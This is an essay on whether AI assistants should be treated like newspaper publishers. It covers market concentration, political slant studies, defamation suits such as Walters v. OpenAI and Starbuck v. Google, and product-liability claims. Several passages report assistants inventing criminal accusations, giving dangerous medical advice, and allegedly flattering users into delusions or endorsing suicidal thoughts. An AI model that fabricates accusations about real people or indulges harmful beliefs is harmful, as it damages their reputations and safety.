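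These audiences are far larger than any newspaper's. The New York Times had a little over 12 million subscribers in autumn 2025, though many more people read some of its articles.

Estimates of market share differ widely. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* cites figures for spring 2026 from the analytics company Similarweb, which gave ChatGPT 53.7 per cent of visits to the major chatbots' websites, Gemini 26.7 per cent, Claude nearly 8 per cent and Grok about 3 per cent. These figures leave out mobile apps. The research firm Graphite included apps and estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81 per cent of sessions across six chatbots in September, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Political questions may be similarly concentrated. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the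 midterms* reports, from the company's own commercial data, that 70 to 85 per cent of people who asked about the American parties or the midterms did so on ChatGPT.

American antitrust agencies measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. Their 2023 merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Similarweb's figures give about 3,700, and Graphite's at least 6,500. Shares of visits can differ from shares of sales, so these scores are only a rough guide, but assistants look concentrated on either estimate. Many local newspaper markets do too, since a town with one daily paper scores 10,000.

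Competition to build the best model is much livelier. In October Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led a widely used index of model ability, ahead of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although Infobae's *Gemini superó los 1.000 millones de usuarios* (2026) notes that only a small group of security specialists could use it. By late November Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led at its highest setting, and the top models tied at a more ordinary setting, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

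A newcomer doesn't have to match these companies to offer a different political outlook. Developers such as DeepSeek publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. These usually trail the best closed models by some months, but they are good enough to answer most questions about politics. Conservative social media companies have launched chatbots to counter what they see as liberal bias, and Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* names two, Gab AI and Truth Search. Launching an assistant with its own editorial line is fairly easy, somewhat as cheap printing made it easy to start a newspaper in 1791, though attracting many users is hard.

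### Whether a second assistant gives a second opinion

Suppose one of the residents who got the wrong $90 figure for the school loan doubts it and asks a second assistant. If the two models tend to make the same mistakes, she will probably find their agreement more reassuring than she should.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have produced 33 per cent. In a second collection of 349 models, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and human test-takers would also agree on them. But the more accurate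 two models were, the more their errors matched, even when different companies had built them. Better models should give the resident fewer wrong answers, but checking with a second model will be less likely to reveal the ones that remain.

Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who used models to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, each using a model picked at random, about a fifth of the applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been unrelated, almost everyone would have got at least one interview. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably unsuitable, but the rest had a much smaller chance of getting one than 20 unrelated rankings would have given them.

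Models also give similar replies when there is no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 replies per request from each model. Replies from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82 on a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

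*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that these scores exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the scores for replies to unrelated requests, which have little in common. Among pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent still scored above 0.8. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 subjects Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Some of the effect remained, however. The original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, and "river" still appeared in 80.5 per cent of 750 new metaphors from 15 models.

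Neither team compared the models with people, but Wenger and Kenett did. Using standard creativity tests, they found that models' answers were much more alike than people's, according to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026). In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) argues that any such finding depends on how much agreement researchers would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions they include.

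Hundreds of newspapers also print the same Associated Press report and repeat any mistake in it. Sharing a good source can be sensible. According to *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all rely on the nonprofit Democracy Works for information on how to vote, and voters don't need competing accounts of when the polls close. But a newspaper reader can see the Associated Press's name at the top of a report, whereas two assistants that agree appear to be independent sources.

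### Whether assistants lean the same way politically

In the Stanford and Dartmouth survey of how Americans judge models' answers, Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all of the 24 models favoured Democratic views. They rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Instructing a model to be neutral reduced the slant they saw.

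*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 role-played dilemmas, such as a dispute over forming a union at work. AI judges scored the values in the replies from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven models averaged between 25 and 39. Grok averaged about −8, but its scores varied so much that this average could be due to chance. The judges also gave a deliberately balanced answer +15.5, so the scores probably overstate how far left the seven models lean.

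The pattern is weaker outside the United States. For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) had six models write essays, speeches and similar texts in Swedish on 107 policy proposals before Sweden's September election. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took much the same positions, while the GPT model usually stayed neutral. Grok was clearly more conservative on migration, crime and gender. It mostly supported making health and school staff report undocumented migrants, while the other five averaged close to neutral on that proposal. No model was significantly closer to one party than to another.

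The sharpest contrast between models comes from a test by Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. Convovo told the models to name one candidate, without hedging, in each of nearly 500 races for Congress and governor in 2026. Grok 4.7 picked Republicans in 92 per cent of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol picked Democrats in 97 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. But Convovo used the interface for software developers, and the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to choose when asked directly.

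Web searches seem to explain much of Grok's result. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats* describes a follow-up on 30 races with searching turned off. GPT-6.1 Sol still chose Democrats in 24 races, but Grok made no choice in 27 and picked Democrats in the other three. With searching on, Grok had cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 per cent of its answers. Editors also favour certain sources, but it isn't clear that anyone at xAI chose Grok's. Each request also carried hidden text that the researchers couldn't read.

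ChatGPT is much more reserved in normal use. Just before the election, researchers had 160 people in five closely contested states ask ChatGPT political questions through their own accounts. It recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, according to CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). With memory on, its answers leaned towards the user's party, but only by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

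Together, these studies suggest that the most popular assistants lean mildly left on American questions, with Grok the main exception. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* describes a test of more than 3,100 questions with the same result. When ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were biased, they leaned left, while Grok mostly leaned right. The three that leaned left account for nearly 90 per cent of the website visits that Similarweb counted. So a conservative who is unhappy with one of them and tries another will probably find a similar slant, and Grok, the clearest alternative, has a small share. Similarly, if a town's three big newspapers all lean the same way, they still compete, but readers have less choice than the number of papers suggests.

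The market for AI assistants could become openly partisan. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares biographies of 1,614 American politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's version read as more conservative than Wikipedia's. The same was true for only about half of Democrats, because Grokipedia moved the most liberal politicians further left.

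In *AI's Political Architecture*, published by Free Systems, Andrew Hall, who co-wrote the Stanford and Dartmouth survey, suggests that models with different, informed views might compete in a healthy way, or a few billionaires might end up controlling what people read. If assistants were openly partisan, users would at least know their slant. But people also use assistants to look up facts, and if Democrats and Republicans got different answers about the crime rate, they would find it harder to debate crime policy.

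A partisan assistant would still confine its users less than a partisan newspaper does, as long as it argued the other side on request. In the Swedish study, all six models usually complied when asked to argue for or against a proposal.

### Why people rarely switch over politics

ChatGPT's share of website visits fell by nearly a third in a year, so people clearly try other assistants. But nothing in the traffic figures suggests that politics is the reason. According to The Decoder, Google is almost certainly steering people to Gemini from Android phones and its search engine.

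Many newspaper readers choose a paper partly for its opinions, but people mostly choose an assistant because it writes good code, costs less or came with their phone. Some use whichever one their employer has bought. A programmer who dislikes how her assistant discusses immigration may well keep it because it writes good code. An AI company can therefore slant its assistant's political answers without losing many customers, as long as the rest of the product is good.

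Switching assistants is also getting harder. OpenAI's new agents, called dots, can read a subscriber's email and calendar, sign in to websites with stored passwords and pay for purchases once the user confirms them. Someone who has set this up can still ask a different assistant about a tax proposal without paying, but she is likely to ask the one she already has open.

### One changed rule, in numbers

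A hypothetical assistant has 100 million American users and has always set out the arguments about a national carbon tax evenly. Its developer then changes one rule, and the assistant starts presenting the tax as the better policy. If 2 per cent of users ask about the tax before the next election, and the new rule changes the minds of 2 per cent of those who ask, 40,000 people will have changed their minds (100,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.02).

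On the same percentages, an editorial in favour of the tax in a newspaper with 5 million readers would change 2,000 minds. But newspaper readers don't have to ask for an editorial, so a larger share of them would see it. All the figures in the table are assumptions, chosen to show how the result varies.

| Case | Audience | Share who see the argument | Share persuaded | People persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
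| Assistant | 100 million | 2% | 2% | 40,000 |
| Newspaper, same percentages | 5 million | 2% | 2% | 2,000 |
| Newspaper, editorial widely read | 5 million | 20% | 2% | 20,000 |
| Assistant, few people ask | 100 million | 0.5% | 2% | 10,000 |
| Assistant, many people ask | 100 million | 10% | 2% | 200,000 |

If the percentages are equal, the whole difference comes from the size of the audience. In practice, the result depends most on how many people ask, which nobody knows even roughly. The CITP researchers cite surveys in which 8 to 40 per cent of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on the wording, and only some of them would ask about one particular tax. The share persuaded matters less to the comparison if it is similar for both, though we can't tell from the persuasion experiments what it would be for a single changed rule.

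The table leaves out competitors. If rival assistants with 25 million users argued against the tax and were equally persuasive, they would win back 10,000 people, and the net effect would fall to 30,000. If their audience were as large as the first developer's, the two effects would cancel out. If the rivals with 25 million users argued for the tax instead, the total would rise to 50,000, the same as if one company owned every assistant. Having several developers therefore gives little protection when their assistants all favour the same side, which is why the research on similar answers matters as much as the market shares.

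### What size might justify

The ethical case for openness grows with a developer's audience. A developer this large should publish its rules on contested questions and announce when it changes them, because its users can't detect a change. About a week after the 2026 election, the CITP researchers repeated their test with 167 people. In 34 of 616 answers, ChatGPT now named a candidate the user should have preferred. The share of its voting-advice answers that cited Democracy Works fell from 78 per cent before the election to zero, according to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026). The researchers had put some questions into the past tense, which may explain part of these changes, but an individual user would hardly have noticed them.

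Size is also a reason for restraint. The developer of a small assistant that advertises its politics can claim most of the freedom of a partisan newspaper. The developer of an assistant that a large share of the country uses for everything is more like the owner of a town's only paper, and should be slower to push its own view where informed people disagree, though it needn't treat settled facts as open questions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already promise something close to this restraint for elections. Prem and Kshirsagar compared the three companies' policies but didn't test whether the assistants follow them.

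Governments can act on market concentration without reviewing what assistants say. In September 2025, after finding that Google had illegally monopolised search, a federal judge in Washington barred it from making exclusive deals to distribute Gemini. European data protection law lets people move the data they have given one service to a rival. This right probably doesn't cover the notes an assistant has inferred about them, but a legislature could extend it to do so. Some scholars also borrow from utility law the idea of a duty to supply business customers on fair terms. Such a duty would help small developers with unusual views.

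Germany goes further for television, where its media law has long presumed that a broadcaster with 30 per cent of the national audience has too much power over opinion. The law can then require the broadcaster to sell channels or give airtime to independent producers. ChatGPT's share is well above 30 per cent on either worldwide estimate, although the rule doesn't cover assistants. A similar rule for assistants might stop the largest developer from buying a rival but still let that developer write its own rules.

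### Why size alone doesn't justify state control of answers

The US Supreme Court upheld newspapers' rights in *Tornillo* despite concentration in the industry, and an American state would need a better argument than market share to dictate what assistants say about a carbon tax.

Other democracies regulate balance in some media. British broadcasters must treat politics with "due impartiality", and few people think this has made Britain undemocratic. But the rule covers even a tiny television channel and exempts the largest national newspaper, so it doesn't depend on an outlet's size. The British regulator also judges finished programmes that anyone can watch, usually after a complaint, whereas a regulator of assistants would have to read private conversations or write its own test questions.

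Test questions are a weak basis for penalties. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that the way researchers construct their prompts changes the political stance they measure, for both a GPT model and Grok. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) notes that Grok falls in the left-leaning majority in some evaluations and is the only right-leaning model in others. A regulator could pick whichever test gave the result it wanted. Hall similarly complains that President Trump's order on "woke AI" doesn't explain how to measure ideological bias or how to avoid censorship.

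State control would also be more concentrated than the market it was meant to correct. In the carbon tax example, the largest developer persuades 40,000 people, and its rivals can win some of them back. A government that required every assistant to favour the tax would reach all 125 million users, and no assistant could lawfully argue the other side.

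## Who answers for a harmful answer

A government that does not interfere with an assistant's opinions may still let people sue when the assistant's answers injure them. People can already sue newspapers that libel them. A developer that claims the same freedom as a newspaper editor should expect people to ask whether it also accepts the same liability.

### What an American publisher pays for

Newspapers' liability for defamation is unusually narrow in the United States. In 1960 *The New York Times* ran a full-page advertisement by civil rights supporters that got several facts wrong about the police in Montgomery, Alabama. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, won $500,000 from an Alabama jury. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court threw out the award and created the actual malice rule, under which a public official must prove a knowing or reckless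 falsehood. The Court later extended this rule to other public figures. Private individuals usually have to prove only carelessness. FIRE emphasises the Court's reasoning that people who fear ruinous damages will also keep quiet about things that are true.

The *Times* had stories in its own files that contradicted the advertisement, but nobody had checked them. The Court held that this didn't prove the paper knew of the errors, because the people responsible for running the advertisement had to know of them. An AI developer could make the same argument about a fact in its training data.

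American publishers owe their readers even less when advice is merely wrong. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the mushroom guide case, the court held that a publisher has no general duty to check the facts in its books. But Putnam had bought finished copies from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited the text. The court did not decide what the authors owed readers. An AI developer has no separate author to hold responsible, because its own system composed the answer.

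### Looking for fault when nobody read the sentence

When a reporter makes up a criminal accusation, a court can examine the reporter's notes and emails and question the editor who approved the story. When a model makes up the same accusation, no employee has seen the sentence, and the model has no state of mind that defamation law recognises.

*Walters v. OpenAI* was the first American case to produce a reasoned ruling on this problem. On May 3, 2023, Fred Riehl, who edits a gun-rights website, wanted a summary of a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had filed against Washington State's attorney general. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes what happened. Riehl pasted in passages from the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then opened a new conversation and gave ChatGPT only the complaint's web address. It first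 replied that it couldn't read documents online, but later produced a summary. In that summary, the foundation was suing Mark Walters, a radio host who had nothing to do with the real lawsuit, for embezzling its money.

OpenAI first argued that the output was not a publication at all. Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, without explaining why. In its next brief OpenAI relied on other arguments, and wrote that the outcome would be the same for "a newspaper, book, or blog". Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Haynes Boone, a law firm, summarises her three grounds, each of which was enough to decide the case:

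1. The output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. ChatGPT had displayed warnings and contradicted itself, and Riehl confirmed within 90 minutes that the story was false.
2. Walters couldn't show fault. He had no evidence that OpenAI was careless, and as a public figure he had to prove actual malice. OpenAI had worked hard to reduce such errors and had warned users about them.
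3. Walters had no damages to recover. He admitted that the output hadn't harmed him, and Riehl was the only person who had received it.

The result seems right on these facts, because Riehl had the real complaint, sat on the foundation's board and had been friends with Walters for more than a decade. But parts of the reasoning would be troubling in a harder case. A newspaper that printed "this paper may contain errors" on every page would still lose libel suits, because people buy it for facts. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) quotes Eugene Volokh's observation that developers promote their assistants as generally reliable and merely acknowledge a risk of error. If a homeowner asks whether a local builder is honest and has no document to check the answer against, a general warning should count for much less than it did with Riehl.

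The ground about fault could also give developers more protection than newspapers have. OpenAI argued that Walters had to show that an employee knew of the output before Riehl saw it, and its expert said that checking outputs for accuracy in real time wasn't technically feasible. On that view, a public figure could almost never win a case over a model's first false answer. A newspaper can't normally make this argument, because someone on its staff has read the story before it is published.

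### What changes after a complaint

It is easier to find a developer at fault once someone has told it about a falsehood. Such notice is the main issue in Robby Starbuck's suit against Google. Starbuck complained publicly in December 2023 about false answers from Bard, Google's assistant at the time, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. His lawsuit concerns 22 later outputs, from August 14 to October 17, 2025, including invented accusations of rape and an invented criminal record. Two letters had reached Google's legal department shortly before the first of these outputs.

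In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) let the suit go ahead partly because the letters might have identified the same falsehoods and reached people who could have corrected them but didn't. She also noted that courts have said little about whose knowledge counts when an AI system produces the statement. The ruling is important but preliminary, since Delaware requires only that a claim be conceivable at this stage, and Google had assumed for the sake of argument that an output can be defamatory. Adams even allowed that Google might have deliberately engineered its AI to damage people like Starbuck, as the AI's own output stated. That output is poor evidence, because a model's answer may agree with a suggestion in the user's question.

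A duty to act on complaints would suit assistants fairly well, but fixing a model is harder than retracting a sentence because the model may repeat the falsehood in different words to the next user. Binns and Edwards describe Alexander Hanff's complaint that ChatGPT was telling people he was dead. OpenAI apparently responded with a filter that stopped ChatGPT from answering questions about him. Such a filter also removes true information, which might benefit a corrupt politician. A court should therefore ask whether the complaint gave good evidence of a specific falsehood and whether the developer made a reasonable effort to correct it, not whether the falsehood ever recurred.

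We have learned less from other American defamation suits. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace expert whom Microsoft's Bing had confused with a convicted terrorist, had to take his claim to private arbitration. Starbuck, a conservative activist, also sued Meta over false statements about him. Meta settled in August 2025 and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. The settlement gave him some influence over Meta's editorial policy, an outcome a court could hardly have ordered.

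Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may have a stronger claim than Walters did. A Google AI answer falsely said that the state's attorney general was suing the company, and Wolf River says customers left after reading it. In autumn 2025 the parties were still disputing whether the case belonged in state or federal court.

### Why Section 230 fits generated text badly

An American newspaper can be liable for a reader's letter in its print edition, but generally not for a reader's comment on its website. The difference comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Facebook can use this defense when a user posts a libel. An AI assistant's developer has more trouble using it, because the developer built and runs the system that composes the answer, and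 the law counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as one of its providers.

Binns and Edwards report a scholarly consensus that immunities like Section 230 shouldn't cover assistants, and OpenAI did not cite Section 230 in its 2024 brief against Walters. The law might still protect some outputs. If an assistant reproduces a restaurant review word for word and names its author, the developer can plausibly argue that the reviewer provided the information. That argument fails when the model adds an accusation that no source made.

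Calling itself an editor may also weaken a company's immunity under Section 230. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died attempting a challenge shown in a video that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her. A federal appeals court reasoned that if recommendations are a platform's own expression, as the Supreme Court suggested in *Moody*, then Section 230 doesn't protect them as somebody else's speech. Not every appeals court agrees. A social media company therefore risks losing immunity by claiming to be an editor, while an AI developer risks less because it probably had little immunity to lose.

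### Treating the assistant as a product

Products liability law lets injured people sue without having to prove that the defendant had a guilty state of mind. In a typical American design-defect case, the plaintiff must show that the defendant sold a product, that its design made it unreasonably dangerous, and that the design caused the injury. Many states also require evidence of a safer design that the seller could have used. A safer AI assistant might have a better age check or a reliable way to stop a conversation in which someone is planning to hurt themselves, just as a safer lawnmower might have a guard over the blade.

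One tracker that FIRE cites lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. In February 2026, a San Francisco court agreed to coordinate 12 of the cases against OpenAI. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. They blame a "sycophantic design" that they say OpenAI released without enough safety testing. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, filed one of the best-known suits. OpenAI responded that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

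Medical advice has led to similar claims. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT mixed dangerous medical advice with spiritual guidance. He says this led him to delay treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. If a health column had given the same advice to every reader, *Winter* would probably protect its publisher. But if ChatGPT was responding to the pastor's own symptoms, his case looks more like one against a careless adviser.

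The suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University are harder because the assistant's user is accused of hurting other people. The family of Tiru Chabba, one of the two people killed, alleges that the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, exchanged thousands of messages with ChatGPT and that it told him how to operate weapons and when the campus would be busiest. Their claims include products liability, gross negligence and failure to warn. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage harm (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*).

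OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT is a product for liability purposes, which matters because products liability traditionally doesn't apply to services. In the California cases it has called ChatGPT a "software based service". In October 2026 it told the Florida court that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, much less a defective one, according to Field (2026). *Garcia* gives the plaintiffs only limited help, because the judge treated Character.AI's app as a product only for some claims and at an early stage, and the case then settled.

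### Ideas, words and design

FIRE objects that an output consists of ideas, and ideas aren't products. In *Winter*, the court distinguished a physical volume of Shakespeare's sonnets from the ideas in it, and explained that only the physical book may be a product. A reader can sue the manufacturer if the binding explodes, but not if he acts on a bad idea in the text. Courts took a similar view when a mother blamed *Dungeons & Dragons* for her son's suicide, and when families of Columbine school shooting victims blamed violent video games.

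*Winter* also contains a passage that helps the other side. Courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, and the judges explained that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass. They suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be a product too. An essay about epilepsy is clearly more like the mushroom guide than a compass. But when an assistant converts a prescription into a daily dosing schedule, the patient may follow it as directly as a pilot follows a chart.

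The plaintiffs mainly respond that they object to how developers built their assistants, not to any idea. This approach recently worked against social media companies. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* describes a California case in which a jury awarded a young user millions of dollars from Meta and YouTube. On June 9, 2026, the judge upheld the verdict, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the user regardless of the content on it. The judge read *Moody* as not addressing harm from design features. Meta expects an appeals court to overturn the ruling.

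In *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, Lyons (2026) doubts that the same argument should work for assistants. Lyons argues that the alleged harm in *Garcia* came entirely from what the chatbot told a boy, so calling it a design-defect claim didn't change what the court would punish. *The Listener's First Amendment* is more sympathetic to the plaintiffs but concedes that an assistant's design and its words are often the same thing.

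A court could sort many of these claims by asking whether a jury can find the defect without deciding that a particular sentence was wrong. A jury can do this when an age check is missing or a system doesn't act on its own safety alerts. It can't do this when the claim is that ChatGPT gave the wrong dose, because that claim is about content, and it fits ordinary negligence better. Claims about flattery fall between these two kinds, because a jury could examine how the developer rewarded agreement during training, but the user would still be harmed by what the system said.

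In the Florida cases, a campus newspaper could lawfully have printed when the student union is busiest, and OpenAI is right that this fact is not dangerous in itself. But a newspaper doesn't see a reader's other questions. The Chabba family's case depends on the whole series of messages, which a developer can scan for signs of danger. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Curley, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned. If the case goes ahead, the company's records should show whether any system or employee had noticed him.

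OpenAI staff had internally flagged the attacker's account before the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but hadn't alerted the authorities. Sam Altman later apologised to the community. We can ask whether those staff acted reasonably without classifying ChatGPT as a product.

No American appeals court has decided whether a general-purpose assistant is a product. Ordinary negligence seems a better basis for most of these claims, because liability would depend on whether the developer tested its model and responded to warnings as a careful company would. The developer would answer for more than Putnam did, which is fair because the developer made the system and can change it. Developers would not have to pay for every mistaken sentence, however. FIRE fears that such broad liability would lead them to withhold useful answers.

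### How Europe assigns responsibility

European law protects publishers less, so a developer would gain less there from being called a publisher. In England, a newspaper can be liable for libel even if it took reasonable care, although the claimant must show serious harm to their reputation and the paper has defences, including one for responsible journalism on matters of public interest.

Who counts as a publisher of automated text is less certain. In 2009 an English judge held that Google wasn't the publisher of short search extracts that linked a training company to the word "scam", because no person had reviewed them. Binns and Edwards think this precedent is now doubtful, because the Court of Appeal later accepted that once Google had received a complaint, it might become a publisher of readers' comments on a blog it hosted.

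A developer that told an English court it had editorial responsibility for its model's outputs would also give up a defence to libel. The Defamation Act 1996 protects someone who took reasonable care and had no reason to suspect a libel, but only if that person was not the statement's author, editor or commercial publisher. The Act defines an editor as anyone with editorial or equivalent responsibility for the statement or for the decision to publish it.

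German courts have gone furthest in treating AI outputs as a company's own words. In January 2026, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely associated two Munich publishing companies with scams. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. A regional court rejected this argument on May 28, partly because none of the linked sources connected the publishers with the companies actually suspected of scams. It ordered Google to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

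The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court compared the summaries to newspaper teasers, for which a publisher is responsible even if readers never open the full article. The court also rejected Google's argument that users could check the sources, noting that the feature would lose much of its value if people generally considered it unreliable. But while it held Google responsible as it would a publisher, it gave Google's opinions weaker protection than a newspaper's, because an algorithm's opinion isn't a person's conviction.

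The ruling is not final. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google would appeal. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees a pattern in four recent German decisions. In one, a Hamburg court held xAI responsible for a false claim Grok made about a campaign group. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may settle part of the question in an appeal from another of the four, decided by a court in Hamm.

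The EU's closest counterpart to *Winter* for physical injuries began with an Austrian newspaper column. It advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer had meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

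The EU has since revised its Product Liability Directive, and the new rules cover products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. They expressly include software and AI systems, and the injured person doesn't have to prove fault. They cover medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury, but not damage to reputation. If the technology's complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, a court may presume it.

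This answers OpenAI's objection that software isn't a product, but it doesn't fully answer FIRE's. The directive's preamble says that information, such as the content of e-books, is not a product. An assistant that fails to activate a safety feature looks like defective software, but one that recommends applying horseradish for two hours might still look like the Austrian newspaper. European courts will have to decide how far that comparison goes.

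### Whether developers argue both sides

Critics suspect that developers claim to be editors when a state regulates them but deny being publishers when someone gets hurt. The filings only partly support this suspicion.

xAI has made the broadest claim to editorial freedom, in Colorado, and the Hamburg decision gave it the matching responsibility. OpenAI is the company that denied publication in *Walters*, but it hasn't brought a case like xAI's. Google comes closest to arguing both sides. Binns and Edwards note that it has persuaded American courts to give its automated search results some First Amendment protection, yet in Munich it denied that an AI summary was its own assertion. Even there, the tension is imperfect, because ranking links and summarising them are different activities, and the two arguments concerned different countries' laws.

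Some of the arguments are also more consistent with each other than critics admit. A developer that calls itself an editor can deny without contradiction that it sells a product, since newspapers say the same about their articles. It can also rely on *Sullivan*, as any publisher would. But it can't easily claim every output as its own expression and then deny responsibility for a false one because no employee had read it.

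A developer that wanted a publisher's standing could accept that it publishes its assistant's answers, and defend itself on whether it was at fault and whether anyone was harmed. It would also need a complaints process that works. According to the judgment in the Munich case, LG München I (2026), the publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on February 2 and also emailed the complaint. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form, which they used. A search on February 10 still produced a similar accusation, and on February 24 Google asked for more information.

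Developers could improve on a newspaper's correction. A newspaper doesn't know which readers saw a false story, but a developer that keeps conversation logs can often find the users who received a false answer and tell them.

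## Matching the analogy to the task, and what it implies for a model's rules

An assistant resembles a publisher in some of its work, and an adviser, a carrier or a utility in the rest. Someone who asks about a political dispute wants something different from a patient who asks the same assistant about a prescription. On this view, the right comparison depends on the request, and a developer's rules can differ from one kind of request to another.

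### An earlier argument about search engines

Legal scholars had a similar argument about search engines years before assistants became popular. In *Speech Engines* (2014), James Grimmelmann described two rival theories. Some people saw a search engine as a conduit, which ought to pass along websites' speech without favouritism. Others saw it as an editor with its own opinions about which sites deserved attention. Grimmelmann thought both theories neglected the person searching, who wants help with a particular purpose. He preferred to call the search engine an adviser, and he wanted the law to protect users' access to good search engines and keep those search engines loyal to them.

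Under this theory, courts have a limited role. People search for different reasons, so no ranking is correct for everyone, and a court can't tell Google that a website belongs in third place. But a search engine misleads its users if it rates a site as useful to them and then ranks it low for some other reason. The same test works quite well for an assistant. Two developers may honestly disagree about how much weight a study of rent control deserves. But if one of them promises balanced answers and trains its model to leave the study out because the result embarrasses a political ally, that developer has been disloyal in Grimmelmann's sense.

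Wu's *Machine Speech* (2013) starts with the purpose of a machine's output. A car alarm determines when to sound and sends a message everyone understands, yet nobody thinks the US Constitution protects it as speech. In Wu's reading of the cases, American courts usually deny protection to carriers, which handle other people's words mechanically, and to tools such as navigation charts, whose information performs a task. They protect "speech products", such as newspapers and video games, which convey somebody's ideas or which somebody has knowingly selected.

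Wu gives the example of a woman who sued Google after its walking directions led her onto a freeway, where a car hit her. Google argued that its directions were protected speech. The court avoided the question, but Wu thought the argument should fail because the map was meant to get her somewhere, not to influence her view of the world.

Wu classed ordinary search results as tools. A newspaper adopts the articles it prints, so people talk about what *The Washington Post* said, but nobody treats a website's claims as Google's. This part of his argument is weaker against AI developers, because people constantly repeat what "ChatGPT said" and the developer's own system wrote the sentence.

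Wu's discussion of automated "concierges" that make recommendations is a better guide. A program that suggests restaurants like the ones a user already visits is a tool, because its suggestions mostly reflect her own habits. A program that reflects its programmer's prejudices, including a snobbish preference for French cooking, is more like a speech product. By this standard, an assistant that turns a prescription into a list of reminder times is a tool, and Barthold's tutor devoted to Augustine and Aquinas is a speech product. But an explanation of how mortgages work contains little about the user and little of the developer's opinion, so Wu's rule of thumb doesn't settle which category it falls into.

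Wu also made an exception for laws motivated by censorship. Courts should review these even when they regulate a tool, mainly for the sake of the people who speak and listen through it. A state therefore couldn't ban criticism of its governor by classifying assistants as tools.

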